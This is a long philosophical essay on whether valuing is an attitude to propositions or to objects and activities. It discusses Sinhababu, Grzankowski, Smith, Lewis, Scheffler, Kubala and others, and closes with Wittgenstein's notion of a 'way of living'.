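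The reviewer objects that this leaves out ordinary desires to do things. Someone who loves philosophy may want to write a paper on a certain topic, and writing it fulfils that desire. On Brewer's account it is hard to see how she could fulfil any desire, since her actions would merely express what she feels, as laughter expresses joy. The objection is strong if Brewer is describing desire in general, but it suggests that his account is a good description of valuing an activity, and fits it better than it fits the desires that such valuing produces. If Ana values living in a small town, she may want to buy the house by the bridge, and buying it will fulfil that want, but it would be strange to say that it had fulfilled her valuing. She may also have moved to the town with only a vague sense of what was good about it and learned the rest from living there.

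### Jenny and Charles

Sinhababu (2015), in *Advantages of Propositionalism*, answers Grzankowski, Montague and Brewer. He thinks they pay too much attention to how people talk. He judges a theory by whether it explains how people act, feel and think, and he argues that attitudes to mere objects explain very little.

Jenny and Charles both desire Johnny Depp. Jenny wants to make love to him, and Charles, a cannibal, wants to eat him. If the object of each desire is just Depp, then they desire the same thing, which Sinhababu finds bizarre. The desires are easy to distinguish if their objects are propositions, because Jenny desires that she make love to Depp and Charles desires that he eat Depp. Saying that they both desire Depp for different reasons doesn't help, because some psychological difference between them must explain why their reasons differ, and the obvious candidate is what each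 of them wants to happen.

Action raises the same problem. Suppose that Jenny also desires chocolate, a diamond necklace and a goldfish. She will try to eat the chocolate, wear the necklace and keep the goldfish in her aquarium, but she won't try to wear the chocolate or keep Depp in the aquarium. We can't predict this from a list of the objects she desires, nor can we predict what would please her or what news she would notice. Likewise, a dog that desires both some meat and Lassie will try to eat the meat but not Lassie. Paul Thagard had argued that most animals cannot represent themselves, or abstract relations, well enough to have propositional desires. Sinhababu replies that whatever makes the dog try to eat the meat rather than mate with it helps give its desire the content that it eat the meat.

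Sinhababu extends the argument to liking and fearing. If Tim likes the taste of chocolate and Lou likes looking at its smooth brown surface, they like different things. Adam would become more frightened if a snake came nearer, but not if it coiled into the shape of the second letter of his name. Sinhababu says we should explain this by attributing to Adam an innate fear of *being near* snakes, which would be the hidden propositional difference between him and Barry.

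He regards "Jenny desires Depp" as shorthand that speakers use when their audience can supply the missing verb. He has no formula for supplying it, and he thinks Grzankowski's analyses failed because they tried to complete every report in the same way. Liefke similarly notes that someone who needs a coffee needs to drink it, while someone who needs a marathon needs to run one, or perhaps to watch one. Restating other attitudes may require more than supplying a verb. Sinhababu suggests that missing Athens is believing that one has left Athens and having an unsatisfied desire to be there. He leaves love undecided, but suspects that it is a rich collection of propositional attitudes, including a desire that the loved person be happy.

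An objectualist could try to move the missing verb into the attitude. Jenny would have an attitude of desiring-to-make-love-to and Charles one of desiring-to-eat, both directed simply at Depp. Sinhababu objects that this creates a separate kind of attitude for everything people want to do with things, such as live in them. It also leaves unexplained why all these attitudes prompt action and give pleasure in much the same way. Propositionalists can say that they are all desires without adding new entities, because everyone in the debate already accepts propositions as the objects of belief.

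Sinhababu shows that a report naming only the object of an attitude omits something we need to predict behaviour. He does not show that adding a verb preserves the report's meaning, and the masseuse is still a counterexample to that claim. Her client likes being massaged by her, which is the kind of interaction Sinhababu wants to add, but does not like her.

### The rejoinder

In *Limits of Propositionalism*, Grzankowski replies by conceding that desires may always be propositional. There is linguistic evidence for this, since "Sally will want a car tomorrow" can mean either that her desire will arise tomorrow or that tomorrow is when she is to have the car. The second reading makes sense if the sentence contains an unspoken "to have". But he finds no such evidence for liking, loving, fearing and hating, which are the attitudes he wants to defend as non-propositional.

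He also points out that objectualists accept all the propositional attitudes that Sinhababu accepts and add attitudes to objects. A person can like Sally and also like that Sally is in town this week. So if Jenny and Charles both like Depp, they like the same thing in one sense, namely Depp, but not in another, because they like different things about him or like doing different things with him. Someone who recognises both kinds of liking can explain why it seems both that they like the same thing and that they don't.

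Sinhababu could then say that the additional attitudes explain nothing. Grzankowski answers that people use them to explain desires all the time. He wants his brother to be happy, for example, because he loves him. Two people may both want to be far from Jones, one because she fears him and the other because he dislikes him. These explanations seem complete without a that-clause.

If reports of attitudes to objects are shorthand for propositional reports, the two versions should have the same possible meanings, and Grzankowski argues that they do not. Someone can want a sloop but no sloop in particular, whereas it is odd to say that Bill fears a man but no man in particular, or that Jones loves a woman but no particular woman. A that-clause allows the unspecific meaning, since Jones can fear that a disease will kill him with no particular disease in mind. The propositional version therefore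 has a possible meaning that the original lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* mentions a possible exception, "Max fears an error in his proof", where Max need not have any specific error in mind. However, it suggests that this sentence is short for "fears that there is an error". It concludes that propositionalism may be correct for some verbs and not for others.

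A propositionalist can drop the claim about shorthand and say that attitudes to objects merely depend on attitudes to propositions, as B does. Grzankowski objects that this spoils good explanations. Suppose a friend is always afraid that small, leashed, toothless dogs will harm him. Asked why, he says that he has a fear of dogs. His answer is informative, but if his fear of dogs just is his fear that dogs will harm him, it only restates the fear he was asked to explain.

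The same objection applies to valuing. If we ask why Ana wants her town to keep its school, "Because she values living there" is a good answer. It would be empty if valuing living there were just having that one desire. It might not be empty if valuing were a large collection of desires, hopes and joys, because we would learn from it that this desire belongs with many others and doesn't come from, say, a worry about house prices. The dependence view is therefore easier to defend for an attitude as complex as valuing than for a simple fear.

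### Two people and one forest

Suppose Jonas and Marit value the same forest. Jonas hunts elk there every autumn, and Marit goes there to sit in silence. When a company plans to fell the trees, they both sign the petition against it. "They both value the forest" explains this well, but it does not explain why, when the hunting season opens, Marit writes to the council asking for a shorter season and Jonas asks for a longer one. Sinhababu would say that they never valued the same thing, while Grzankowski would say that they did, and that each of them had other attitudes too.

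We can also describe the disagreement by naming the activities each of them values. Jonas values hunting in the forest, and Marit values sitting there in silence. These reports contain the detail that Sinhababu demands, since we can infer from the first that Jonas will buy a licence, take pleasure in fresh tracks and notice news about elk numbers. Yet neither report has a that-clause. Sinhababu assumes that a relation such as eating or hunting must belong either to a proposition or to a special kind of attitude, but it can also be part of an activity. Jonas and Marit have the same attitude, valuing, to different activities, so we don't need a new attitude of valuing-to-hunt-in.

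| Report | What it helps to explain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas values the forest | He opposes felling it | What he likes to do there |
| Jonas values hunting in the forest | He buys a licence and opposes a ban on hunting | Whether he cares about hunting there himself or about the hunt going on |
| Jonas wants it to be the case that he hunts in the forest this October | He takes a week off work in October | Why he wants to |

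Sinhababu responds to a similar proposal about liking by asking how people who like properties differ from someone who is pleased merely that those properties occur somewhere in the universe. At forty, Jonas cared about hunting in the forest himself. At eighty, too frail to hunt, he may value it in this detached way and be content that his neighbours still do it. If activities are what Jonas values, we can mark this difference by saying, as Lewis does about wanting, that the younger Jonas is related to a property he would have himself.

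At this point the two sides nearly agree. Liefke treats the object of "I want to have a sloop" as the set of pairs ⟨x, w⟩ such that person x has a sloop in world w. This object is true or false of a person in a world, not of a world alone, but she does not think it a serious challenge to propositionalism. Sinhababu is willing to count Lewis as a propositionalist, and *Non-Propositional Attitudes* also puts Lewis's properties on the propositional side. By that generous standard, the object of Jonas's valuing would also count as propositional, since it would be the set of pairs ⟨x, w⟩ such that x hunts in the forest in w.

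The tests from the rejoinder support the same conclusion. "Ana will value a garden next year" can only mean that the valuing will happen next year, so there is no sign of an unspoken "to have". But "Ana will value living in a small town next year" can also mean that next year is when she will live there. "Ana values living in a small town" need not be about any particular town, but it is hard to hear "Ana values a neighbour" as being about no neighbour in particular. Reports of valuing an activity behave like reports of desire because they already contain the verb that propositionalists have to add elsewhere. Grzankowski's complaint about putting the wrong thing in the object position is also much weaker for activities. Replacing Sally with the state of affairs that Sally is pretty changes what the attitude is about, while replacing "living in a small town" with "that she lives in a small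 town" changes very little.

Valuing an activity still differs from an ordinary propositional attitude because nothing satisfies it. *Non-Propositional Attitudes* proposes that an attitude is propositional if, were the proposition true, things would be as the person believes, hopes or wants them to be. If Jonas wants to hunt tomorrow and does, things are as he wanted. If he values hunting and hunts tomorrow, he has lived in accordance with his value, but he has not satisfied it in the way he satisfied the want. Valuing an activity is therefore a middle case, because its object has almost all the structure of a proposition but does not specify a condition that would satisfy the value.

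Naming the activity someone values does not fully specify what they value about it. One hunter may value hunting in the forest for the meat and another for the mornings with his father. Brewer raised this problem against propositionalism, using the example of a desire to go fishing, which might be about trout, mountains or wading in cold streams. Sinhababu replied that each of these desires to fish serves a different, more fundamental desire, and that Brewer's own theory needs the same explanation. Propositions can also leave out details of what someone wants. Grzankowski remarks that Charles, who wants to eat Depp, may not want to eat him covered in wasabi.

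Reports about activities also cannot replace reports about objects. Jonas may value hunting in the forest without valuing the forest itself, so that he would not regret losing it if the next valley had as many elk. Marit may move abroad, never expect to return, and still value the forest as much as ever. Sinhababu would presumably say that she desires that the forest remain standing. She does, but if we ask her why, she will say that the forest matters to her, which seems to give the reason for her desire rather than repeat it.

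Nordby's "objects" and "activities" therefore need different verdicts, because the argument against restating valuing in terms of propositions is strongest for objects such as forests and friends and weakest for activities and ways of living, which are what he means by personal values. His claim that these values are not beliefs is easier to defend. A belief that the activity is good might be part of a propositional analysis, but the cases of the masochist, the developer and the homesick woman give little reason to think it could be the whole analysis.

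## Cases in which valuing and believing valuable come apart

The belief that a thing is good is the most obvious candidate among the attitudes to propositions that might make up valuing. Someone who *believes* small-town life *valuable* judges it good or worthwhile, whether or not she is attached to it herself. Philosophers have described people who seem to believe something valuable without valuing it, and others who seem to do the reverse. Neither case would be possible if valuing something were just believing it valuable. Both kinds help to test the main accounts of valuing.

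### Smith's belief account

The philosopher Michael Smith wrote in 1992 that "valuing is believing valuable", a claim that Kubala (2017) quotes and rejects in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*.

Valuing something moves people to act, but a belief on its own may seem unable to, which is a difficulty for Smith. He had already addressed it in his contribution to the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989). Suppose Ana is deciding whether to take a job in the capital. She considers what is desirable about going and about staying, in order to act on her conclusion, and concludes that staying is more desirable. Smith asks what further consideration could move her if she could coherently think "staying is desirable, but so what?" Adding a desire to do whatever is desirable would not help, because that desire would also have to come from her deliberation, through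 a judgement that it is desirable to do what is desirable, and the same question arises about this judgement. Smith concludes that judging an option desirable normally already brings some desire for it.

Smith quotes Michael Stocker's description of abnormal cases, in which people see all the good they could do but, through illness, tiredness or despair, lack the will to do it. Smith replies that such people are irrational, at least in the sense that these conditions would not interfere with a perfectly rational person's thinking.

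David Lewis had a different worry, that equating valuing with believing valuable would make his definition of value circular. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999), a reprint of his contribution to the symposium, proposes that a value is anything of the right kind that we would tend to value under ideal conditions. If valuing is believing valuable, then a value is anything of the right kind that we would tend, under those conditions, to believe is a value. This defines "value" in terms of itself, so nobody could learn from it what a value is. Kubala notes that circularity threatens any such account that doesn't explain what believing something valuable consists in.

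In the version of Smith's explanation given in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own* (Sayre-McCord and Smith 2014), to believe something desirable is to believe that a desire for it would appropriately survive experience, information and reflection. This explanation is not circular, because it mentions desire but not valuing.

But the explanation requires people to have a belief that some of them reject. Richard Holton objected in 1996 with the case of the Muggletonians, a religious sect who held that the path of Reason led to evil, and that a fully rational person would become corrupt enough to blaspheme against God. On Smith's account, roughly, what someone values is what she thinks she would desire if she were fully rational. This implies that the Muggletonians valued blasphemy, which they did not. John Bigelow and Smith replied that Holton's reading of the account was too rationalistic.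 They may be right that Smith's "rational" does not mean what the sect meant by "Reason", but then it is less clear that ordinary people who value things have any belief about what they would want if they were fully rational.

### Believing valuable without valuing

Simpler examples are stronger evidence against the belief account. Samuel Scheffler says that he regards folk dancing, bird-watching and the study of Bulgarian history as valuable activities but does not value them. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir similarly writes that one can judge the Icelandic sagas valuable without "being emotionally and motivationally invested" in them.

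In a 1975 paper, Gary Watson explained free action in terms of an agent's values, which he treated as her judgements about what is worth doing. In 1987 he wrote that this earlier work "conflates valuing with judging good", and that this was a mistake because judging something good is not always connected with motivation.

Smith's reply about despair does not help with these examples, because a person who admires the sagas but never opens one need not be ill, tired or irrational. Kubala's explanation is that people have limited emotion, motivation and time for valuing things, but can in principle judge any number of things to be valuable.

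Someone who wants to keep the belief account could narrow it. Smith's argument about deliberation concerns judgements about what it is desirable *for oneself to do*, and "the sagas are valuable" is not a judgement of that kind. Perhaps Ana values living in a small town if and only if she believes it desirable that *she* live in one. This version avoids the problem with the sagas but has trouble with other cases. Suppose Ana's cousin compares several places and concludes that a small town would be best for her, partly because she thinks quiet is good in itself. She moves there without reluctance. She has the belief, and it has moved her to act, as Smith's argument requires. Yet if she has no particular feeling for the life there, and would leave next year for a place she judged slightly better, few people would say that she valued living in a small town, though most would call her choice reasonable.

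People also come to value something differently from how they come to believe it valuable. Na'aman (2015), in *Loving, Valuing, Regretting, and Being Oneself*, imagines a friend who is an expert on music telling him that a certain Bach toccata is a masterpiece. He can justifiably believe on her word that it is valuable, though he has never heard it and has no idea what is good about it, but nobody could come to value the toccata that way. Na'aman says that for a long time he wanted to value philosophy by engaging in it, and was convinced that it was worthwhile, but needed years of practice before he felt able to. This fits Nordby's concern about dialogue. A visitor might persuade Ana in an afternoon that life in the capital has many merits without changing what she values.

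Valuing something and believing it valuable are still connected, however. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, holds that the standard way to find out whether something has basic value is to understand what it is like and see whether one responds to it with feeling and motivation. The response may be vicarious: a reader who will never love the sagas can imagine what they mean to someone who does, and judge them valuable on that basis. If this is right, judgements of value depend on a capacity for valuing, even when the person judging does not value the thing herself.

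Smith defended the belief account, a purely cognitive view of valuing, in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He and Sayre-McCord later reject it in a footnote, on the grounds that a person who has no desire for something does not count as valuing it.

### Adding a desire, or wanting to want

Sayre-McCord and Smith instead propose that someone values a thing when she desires it and believes that what she desires is good. On this view, the admirer of the sagas does not value them, because she lacks the desire.

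Lewis had proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it, which requires no belief about its value. In his example, an addict desires his drug but hates having the desire. Since he does not value the drug, valuing can't simply be desiring. He does want to want an ordinary, sober state of mind, and Lewis says this is what he values. The account also avoids circularity, since it explains valuing without using the idea of value.

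Harry Frankfurt had already used desires about desires to explain what makes a desire truly a person's own. On his view, a desire is her own if she wants it to lead her to act and has no higher-order aversion to wanting this. Other philosophers have used the idea to explain valuing, although Frankfurt argued that it could not do so.

Sayre-McCord and Smith describe a person who has a desire and wants it to be effective, but thinks that one or both of these desires would not survive reflection. Ana would be such a person if, in the capital shortly after her father's death, she wanted to move home and wanted that desire to be effective, but believed that it was only grief and that a few months' thought would end it. Sayre-McCord and Smith find it incredible that such a person values what she desires. They make a similar objection to Michael Bratman, who appeals to a policy of treating a desire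 as a source of reasons. They doubt that the policy gives the desire any special standing if someone can have the policy while believing that the desire gives her no reason at all.

People can also want to want something for reasons that have nothing to do with the thing itself. If Ana's husband loved the capital, she might wish for his sake that she wanted to live there. She would desire to desire city life but would not yet value it. A defender of Lewis can answer that the desire to desire must not be a means to something else. That requirement excludes this case but not the case of grief.

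Smith also argues that evaluations have more structure than desires. An evaluation involves both how certain a person is that something matters and how much she thinks it matters. Ana might be sure that the town loses something small when a café closes, but unsure whether it loses something great as its dialect dies out. How strongly it is rational for her to be moved depends on both certainty and importance, and a single strength of desire cannot represent the two separately. Desires to desire might do better, because the strength of the second-order desire could represent certainty and the strength of the desire she wants to have could represent importance. But the match looks imperfect, since Ana could long to care more about the dialect, perhaps because her grandmother cared about it, and still be just as unsure that it matters.

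The combination of desire and belief is too weak a condition for valuing. Someone who thinks bird-watching a fine activity, and who feels a passing wish on a sunny morning to try it, has both the desire and the belief, but it would be an exaggeration to say that she values bird-watching. Sayre-McCord and Smith could exclude her, since in the same paper they distinguish robust desires, which are stable under experience and reflection, from fragile ones. However, they use robustness to explain which desires are characteristic of a person and do not make it a condition on valuing.

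### Caring, and different ways of valuing

In his later work, Frankfurt wrote mainly about caring. A person who cares about something has a lasting stake in it, so she gains when it does well and loses when it suffers. If valuing is caring, the woman with a passing interest in birds does not value bird-watching, and neither does the cousin who chose her town from a list. The account is less convincing about people who care in spite of themselves. A man may care for decades about what his old schoolmates think of his house, and despise himself a little for it. We would naturally say that he cares about their opinion, but it would be odd to say that he values it.

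Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) treats valuing as a complex of responses rather than a single attitude. According to Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Anderson holds that valuing something involves perception, emotion, deliberation, desire and conduct, and that distinct standards govern these responses. Loving, respecting and admiring are different ways of valuing, and each calls for its own responses. Piper adds that the responses must fit together. Parents who love their children are proud when the children achieve something and alarmed when the children are in danger. If the parents felt the pride but only mild regret at the danger, we could not properly say that they valued their children.

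This helps to explain why we can predict so little from "Ana values x" until we know what x is. She may love her neighbours, respect the harbour pilot's skill and enjoy the quiet, and "values" covers all three. She would respond quite differently to the loss of the pilot's skill than to the loss of a neighbour.

Anderson also thinks that valuing requires people to express their regard for the object and establish a relationship with it in the world. Piper agrees that someone who is never moved to do so either lacks the feelings she claims to have or has only "armchair" values, but denies that valuing is necessarily connected with action, since a person may be unable to express what she values. If Ana has to nurse her mother in the capital for ten years, she may do nothing in that time to express her attachment to small-town life, yet remain attached to it throughout.

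### Scheffler's four conditions

Scheffler's account of valuing combines a belief with several kinds of response. In his essay "Valuing" (2010), he gives four conditions that anyone must meet to value something, such as a person, object, activity or ideal, for more than its usefulness.

| Scheffler's condition | In Ana's case | What the attitude is directed at |
|---|---|---|
| A belief that X is good, valuable or worthy | She believes that living in a small town is good | A proposition |
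| A susceptibility to a range of emotions about X, depending on the context | She loves the life there, and fears that the school will close | Sometimes X itself, sometimes a proposition |
| A disposition to experience these emotions as merited or appropriate | When she is away, her homesickness seems to her to fit what she is missing | The emotion; also a proposition, if this experience is a judgement *that* the emotion is merited |
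| A disposition to treat certain considerations about X as reasons for action when she deliberates | That the school may close counts, for her, in favour of going to the council meeting | A proposition, namely the consideration |

Only the belief clearly has to be an attitude to a proposition *about the value of X*. The considerations that Ana treats as reasons are also propositions, but they concern schools and council meetings, and she can act on them without thinking about the worth of small-town life in general. Her emotions seem to have objects of different kinds. A propositionalist would try to restate her love of the life there as an attitude to a proposition, and would face the objections about liking based on the masochist and masseuse examples. If those objections succeed, then on Scheffler's account some parts of valuing have a proposition as their object and others have a way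 of living, so valuing includes a belief but is not itself one.

Na'aman argues that someone can meet all four conditions without valuing the thing. Scheffler himself says that people who do not value folk dancing should still recognise some reasons concerning it, such as a reason not to disrupt the dancers without good cause. Na'aman thinks these minimal reasons include reasons to feel certain emotions. A man who does not enjoy opera but believes it valuable may regret the closing of the only opera house in town and think his regret appropriate. Many people who had never heard of certain ancient artefacts in Iraq were appalled when the Islamic State destroyed them. They believed the artefacts valuable, took their emotions to be merited, and would have counted the threat of destruction as a reason to act, but Na'aman denies that they valued the artefacts.

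Scheffler could reply that he requires a *range* of emotions, and that regret over a closure is only one. Na'aman thinks the difference lies in the person's reasons, not in degree. He holds that a person who values something takes herself to have reasons particular to her, beyond those she thinks everyone has. He values Ness-Ziona, the Israeli town where he grew up, and has reason to lament that suburbs have replaced the orchards of his childhood. A visitor who agrees that the orchards were lovely does not have that reason. This account is persuasive for home towns, vocations and friends, and so for most of what Nordby calls personal values. It fits general values less well, since a person who values justice may think that everyone has the same reasons she has.

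### Valuing without believing valuable

Scheffler holds that valuing X requires believing that X is good. Kubala thinks that people can meet Scheffler's other three conditions without this belief, and that those who do still value X.

Kubala's main example is Rafael, who thinks professional sport is worthless. Rafael believes that athletes earn far more than their usefulness to society justifies, that supporters invent rivalries that sometimes lead to violence, and that spectators are wasting their time. Then he spends the summer of 2008 in Munich during the European football championship. He starts watching matches in pubs, learns about the German players and discusses them with friends. He is frustrated when Spain scores in the final and disappointed when Germany loses. He regards these feelings as appropriate and is not ashamed of them. At first he does not notice that he values football,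 which Kubala calls a case of *Ignorance*. Later someone points out his behaviour and asks whether following football is a worthy pursuit. He still says no, which is a case of *Denial*.

One objection is that Rafael already believes football is valuable but has not yet put it into words. Kubala answers that Rafael may have a *disposition to believe* this, but being ready to form a belief is different from already having it. Rafael's new feelings and habits are the only grounds for ascribing even the disposition, so any explanation of his valuing would have to start with them. Kubala gives a similar answer to the suggestion that Rafael has picked up an implicit belief, as people pick up biases they would not endorse.

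The strength of this answer depends on what beliefs are. *Desiring, Valuing, and Believing Good* (2012) suggests that valuing one thing over another involves almost the same patterns of behaviour, experience and thought as believing it more valuable. If the belief consists only of those patterns, then whatever Rafael says, his summer is good evidence that he has the belief.

Rafael may instead value only the "buzz" of the tournament. He could then consistently believe that football is worthless and that the buzz is valuable because it brings people together. Kubala accepts that this may be true of some people and offers a test. If Rafael still follows matches and cares about the results after the tournament has ended, he probably values football itself. Even during the tournament, his frustration is about goals and results, not the atmosphere in the pub.

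Many such pleasures are relaxing, but people can value them as more than a means to relaxation. Kubala gives the example of a trashy television show that he watches regularly and would be upset to lose. He admits that other shows would probably relax him more, but he has no feeling for them. People who value something only as a means can give it up without a sense of loss once they have another way to get the same benefit, and Kubala could not give up this show that way.

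A harder objection is that nobody can experience such emotions as appropriate without believing that their objects are good. Kubala calls this clearly false for emotions about bad things, since we experience anger at an insult and sadness at the end of a friendship as appropriate. But the sadness example seems to help his opponent, because the end of a friendship merits sadness only if the friendship was good. If the cancellation of a show also merits sadness, it is natural to suppose that something good has been lost. Kubala says that the cancellation might seem to merit sadness only because he is emotionally vulnerable to it. That is a much weaker kind of merit, and it is doubtful that Scheffler had it in mind.

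A remaining suggestion is that Rafael believes football has only *personal* value. Kubala replies that personal value belongs to things like a tattered childhood doll, which nobody else could relate to in the same way, whereas anyone might come to enjoy the same show. But this is a narrow idea of personal value. Nordby's skiing is a personal value in his sense, even though millions of people ski. Rafael could believe that football is worth *his* evenings and deny that it has any worth others ought to recognise. It would be hard for him to deny that it is worth his evenings while he plans his week around the matches and sees no reason to change.

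So Kubala's examples show most clearly that people can value something without believing it valuable in an impersonal sense, and at one point he states his conclusion in this restricted form. Even the restricted conclusion is important for Ana. She may value small-town life while thinking it no better than life anywhere else, and even if she has no answer when her brother asks what is so good about it. The examples do not settle whether she must at least believe that it is good for *her*.

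Kubala limits his claim to things that a person does not believe to be harmful or wrong, although Rafael's complaint about violence comes close to such a belief. Other cases fall outside that limit. Sayre-McCord and Smith discuss Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes that Jim is Miss Watson's property and that helping him makes things worse. They say that Huck acts freely, because he responds to the humanity he shares with Jim. On their definition, however, he does not value what he is doing, since he does not believe it is good. Many readers would say instead that Huck values Jim's freedom more than he has been able to admit. Those readers have a reason to drop the belief condition even where the person's considered judgement is negative.

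In Svavarsdóttir's example, a person cares a great deal about having clean and tidy surroundings but doubts that tidiness is of great value. Svavarsdóttir uses the example against Lewis's claim that values cannot differ from what we are disposed to value. Lewis would have asked for a detailed story about how something specific could be a value that we are not disposed to value, or the reverse. The example therefore needs more detail to work as an objection to his theory of *value*, but it is a believable description of someone who values tidiness. It does not count against desiring to desire as an account of *valuing*, because the person may be happy to want tidiness.

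### Valuing as having a sentiment

Mauro Rossi and a co-author have recently proposed that to value something is to have a sentiment towards it, which does not require believing that it is valuable. They object to accounts based on desire, desires about desires, belief or caring, and to combinations of these. Philosophers usually understand a sentiment as a lasting affective state that shows itself in many different emotions. A person who loves her town feels joy, worry, pride and homesickness at different times, and she still loves it when she feels none of them. Since there are many types of sentiment, there are equally many ways of valuing things on this account. It therefore preserves Anderson's insight without requiring, as she does, that valuing be expressed in conduct.

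The sentiment account gives plausible answers about most of the people in the examples. On this account, the admirer of the sagas, who has no sentiment towards them, does not value them, while Rafael values football because he has developed a sentiment towards it. Regret at the closing of an opera house, or a sunny morning's interest in birds, is too brief and isolated to be a sentiment. The account also fits objectualism, because people seem to love or cherish a town, a friend or a way of living. However, some of the resulting emotions, such as the fear that the school will close, have propositions as their objects.

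The account has difficulty with hostile or unwelcome sentiments. Philosophers usually count hatred as a sentiment, but someone who hates small towns does not value them in the ordinary sense. A defender of the account can treat hatred as a way of *dis*valuing, but must then explain what makes a sentiment favourable without reintroducing a belief that its object is good. The man who cares too much about his schoolmates' opinion is also a problem, because his concern is as lasting and emotionally rich as many loves.

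### Before we may say that Ana values small-town life

The accounts differ in what they require of Ana and in how they classify two of her neighbours. The *admirer* sincerely thinks small-town life is a good way to live but is unmoved by it. The *doubter* is deeply attached to that life and at ease with his feelings, but does not believe there is anything good about it.

| Account | What must be true of Ana | Does the admirer value it? | Does the doubter? |
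|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's belief account | She believes that small-town life is valuable | Yes | No |
| Sayre-McCord and Smith | She desires that life and believes it good | No | No |
| Lewis | She wants to want that life | Only if he wishes it attracted him | Yes, if he wants to go on wanting it |
| Caring | She has a lasting stake in that life | No | Yes |
| Anderson | She has the responses that belong to some way of valuing it, and expresses them | No | Probably |
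| Scheffler | She meets all four of his conditions | No | No |
| Kubala | She meets Scheffler's conditions other than the belief | No | Yes |
| Rossi and co-author | She has a sentiment, such as love, towards that life | No | Yes |

Only the account that Smith has abandoned clearly implies that the admirer values the thing admired. The others require some desire, feeling or commitment, so asking Ana whether small-town life is a good way to live is not enough to establish that she values it. It would be more useful to know whether she misses it when she is away, what news from the town she follows, and what she would give up to stay.

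Accounts that include the doubter still differ over someone who is attached to small-town life but thinks the attachment childish. For Scheffler and Kubala, he does not value that life, because he does not experience his feelings as appropriate. Na'aman would say he does, since Na'aman thinks it quite common to value a place very much while believing that one should not care about it. Ordinary speech does little to settle the disagreement, because it seems a friend could truthfully say either "he values it in spite of himself" or "he can't let go of it, but he doesn't really value it."

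## What Wittgenstein's "way of living" can support

Nordby calls personal values attitudes to "ways of living", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. He does not claim that Wittgenstein argued that caring about a way of living is a different kind of thing from believing. Such an argument would give Nordby support that does not depend on the grammar of "values". He admits that the distinction between beliefs and values is not explicit in Wittgenstein's writings. He thinks his own analysis is consistent with them, but he leaves the question of interpretation aside and cites two of Wittgenstein's books for the phrase without giving a page.

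### The builders

Nordby connects ways of living with "forms of life" (*Lebensformen*). Hacker (2015), in *Forms of Life*, traces the term back to about 1800 and lists several later uses, including Eduard Spranger's *Lebensformen* of 1914, which described six human temperaments, such as the theoretical, the economic and the religious. These temperaments somewhat resemble personal values, since they concern what matters most to different people. Wittgenstein used the term rarely and in a different sense. Hacker finds it three times in the *Philosophical Investigations*, while Boncompagni (2015), in *Elucidating Forms of Life*, counts five, apparently because she includes material that older editions print as Part II.

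Early in *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) imagines a builder and an assistant whose whole language consists of the words "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". The builder calls out a word, and the assistant brings the stone he has learned to bring at that call. Wittgenstein calls this a language-game, a term he also uses for language together with the actions that go with it. The builders have no sentence "Bring me a slab", so "Slab!" is not short for it. To find out what the word means, we would have to watch what they do with the stones and how they train their children. Wittgenstein therefore remarks in section 19 that "to imagine a language means to imagine a form of life". In section 23, he adds that speaking is part of an activity, or of a form of life, and gives examples such as reporting an event, telling a joke, thanking and praying.

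Wittgenstein then imagines a game in which the assistant reports how many slabs are in a pile. "Five slabs" can be a report or an order, even in the same tone of voice. The two differ in the part the words play in the game. If there are only four slabs, the report is false, but an order for five simply can't be carried out.

In the original game, we have no reason to say that the assistant *values* slabs, since he brings them when told to, just as he brings beams. But suppose he sets aside slabs of a certain grey stone, cleans them, protests when the builder wants to use one to fill a ditch, and teaches an apprentice to pick out more. Then we might well say that he values that stone, although his language has no word for valuing. We would be judging by what he does over time, with the stones and with other people. But we ascribe beliefs on similar grounds. If he steps around the same plank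 every morning, we may say he believes that it is rotten.

In section 241 an imagined critic asks whether human agreement decides what is true. Wittgenstein replies that what people *say* is true or false, and that their agreement in language is "not agreement in opinions but in form of life". Hacker explains this using the example of measuring. Agreeing that a certain ruler is a metre long is no use unless we also agree on how to lay it against things and read off the result. Our results must mostly match too, or measuring would die out. Given this agreement, two people can disagree about the length of a table.

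### "Although it's belief"

The phrase "a way of living" appears in a remark about religion in *Culture and Value*, a posthumous collection of Wittgenstein's notes. He suggests that religious belief must be something like "a passionate commitment to a system of reference". Although it is belief, he continues in the English translation, "it's really a way of living, or a way of assessing life". The 1980 bilingual edition dates the remark to 1947, by which time he had already completed the sections on the builders.

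The German draws a weaker contrast than the English: *obgleich es Glaube ist, doch eine Art des Lebens*. *Doch* here means "still" or "all the same", and no word in the sentence means "really". Wittgenstein is saying that religious belief is belief and, all the same, a way of living, though English readers could easily think he is denying that it is truly belief. *Glaube* can also mean "faith", so he need not have had in mind anything like Ana's belief that small towns are safe. He also doesn't use the word *Lebensform* here.

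Other remarks from the same year suggest that Wittgenstein was contrasting scientific belief with some other attitude that he was still willing to call belief, sometimes in quotation marks. He writes that one can "fight, hope and even believe without believing scientifically". After a misfortune, one person asks whose fault it was and another says that it was God's will, and he thinks this expresses a difference in how they live. He adds that a command, such as telling oneself not to be resentful, could serve much the same purpose as "It is God's will". He does not distinguish believing from valuing in any of these remarks. If a belief can be a way of living, then a connection with ways of living cannot be what sets values apart from beliefs.

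A way of living also differs from an attitude *to* one. Ana can value small-town life during her year in the capital, when she is not living it. It is harder to see how someone could have a religious belief of the kind Wittgenstein describes without living accordingly. Someone who admires monks from a distance has an attitude to their way of living without sharing their faith.

Wittgenstein's account of religious teaching suits Nordby better. The teacher has to describe the system of reference and also appeal to the pupil's conscience, and the pupil must then take hold of the system of his own accord. Wittgenstein compares the pupil to someone who sees that his situation is hopeless, is shown a means of rescue, and runs to grasp it. Nordby similarly thinks that more information is not enough to make people adopt a new way of living. But Wittgenstein's pupil also has to understand the teacher's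 description, so the resulting commitment seems to include some picture of how things are, whereas Nordby says that a personal value involves no representation of the world.

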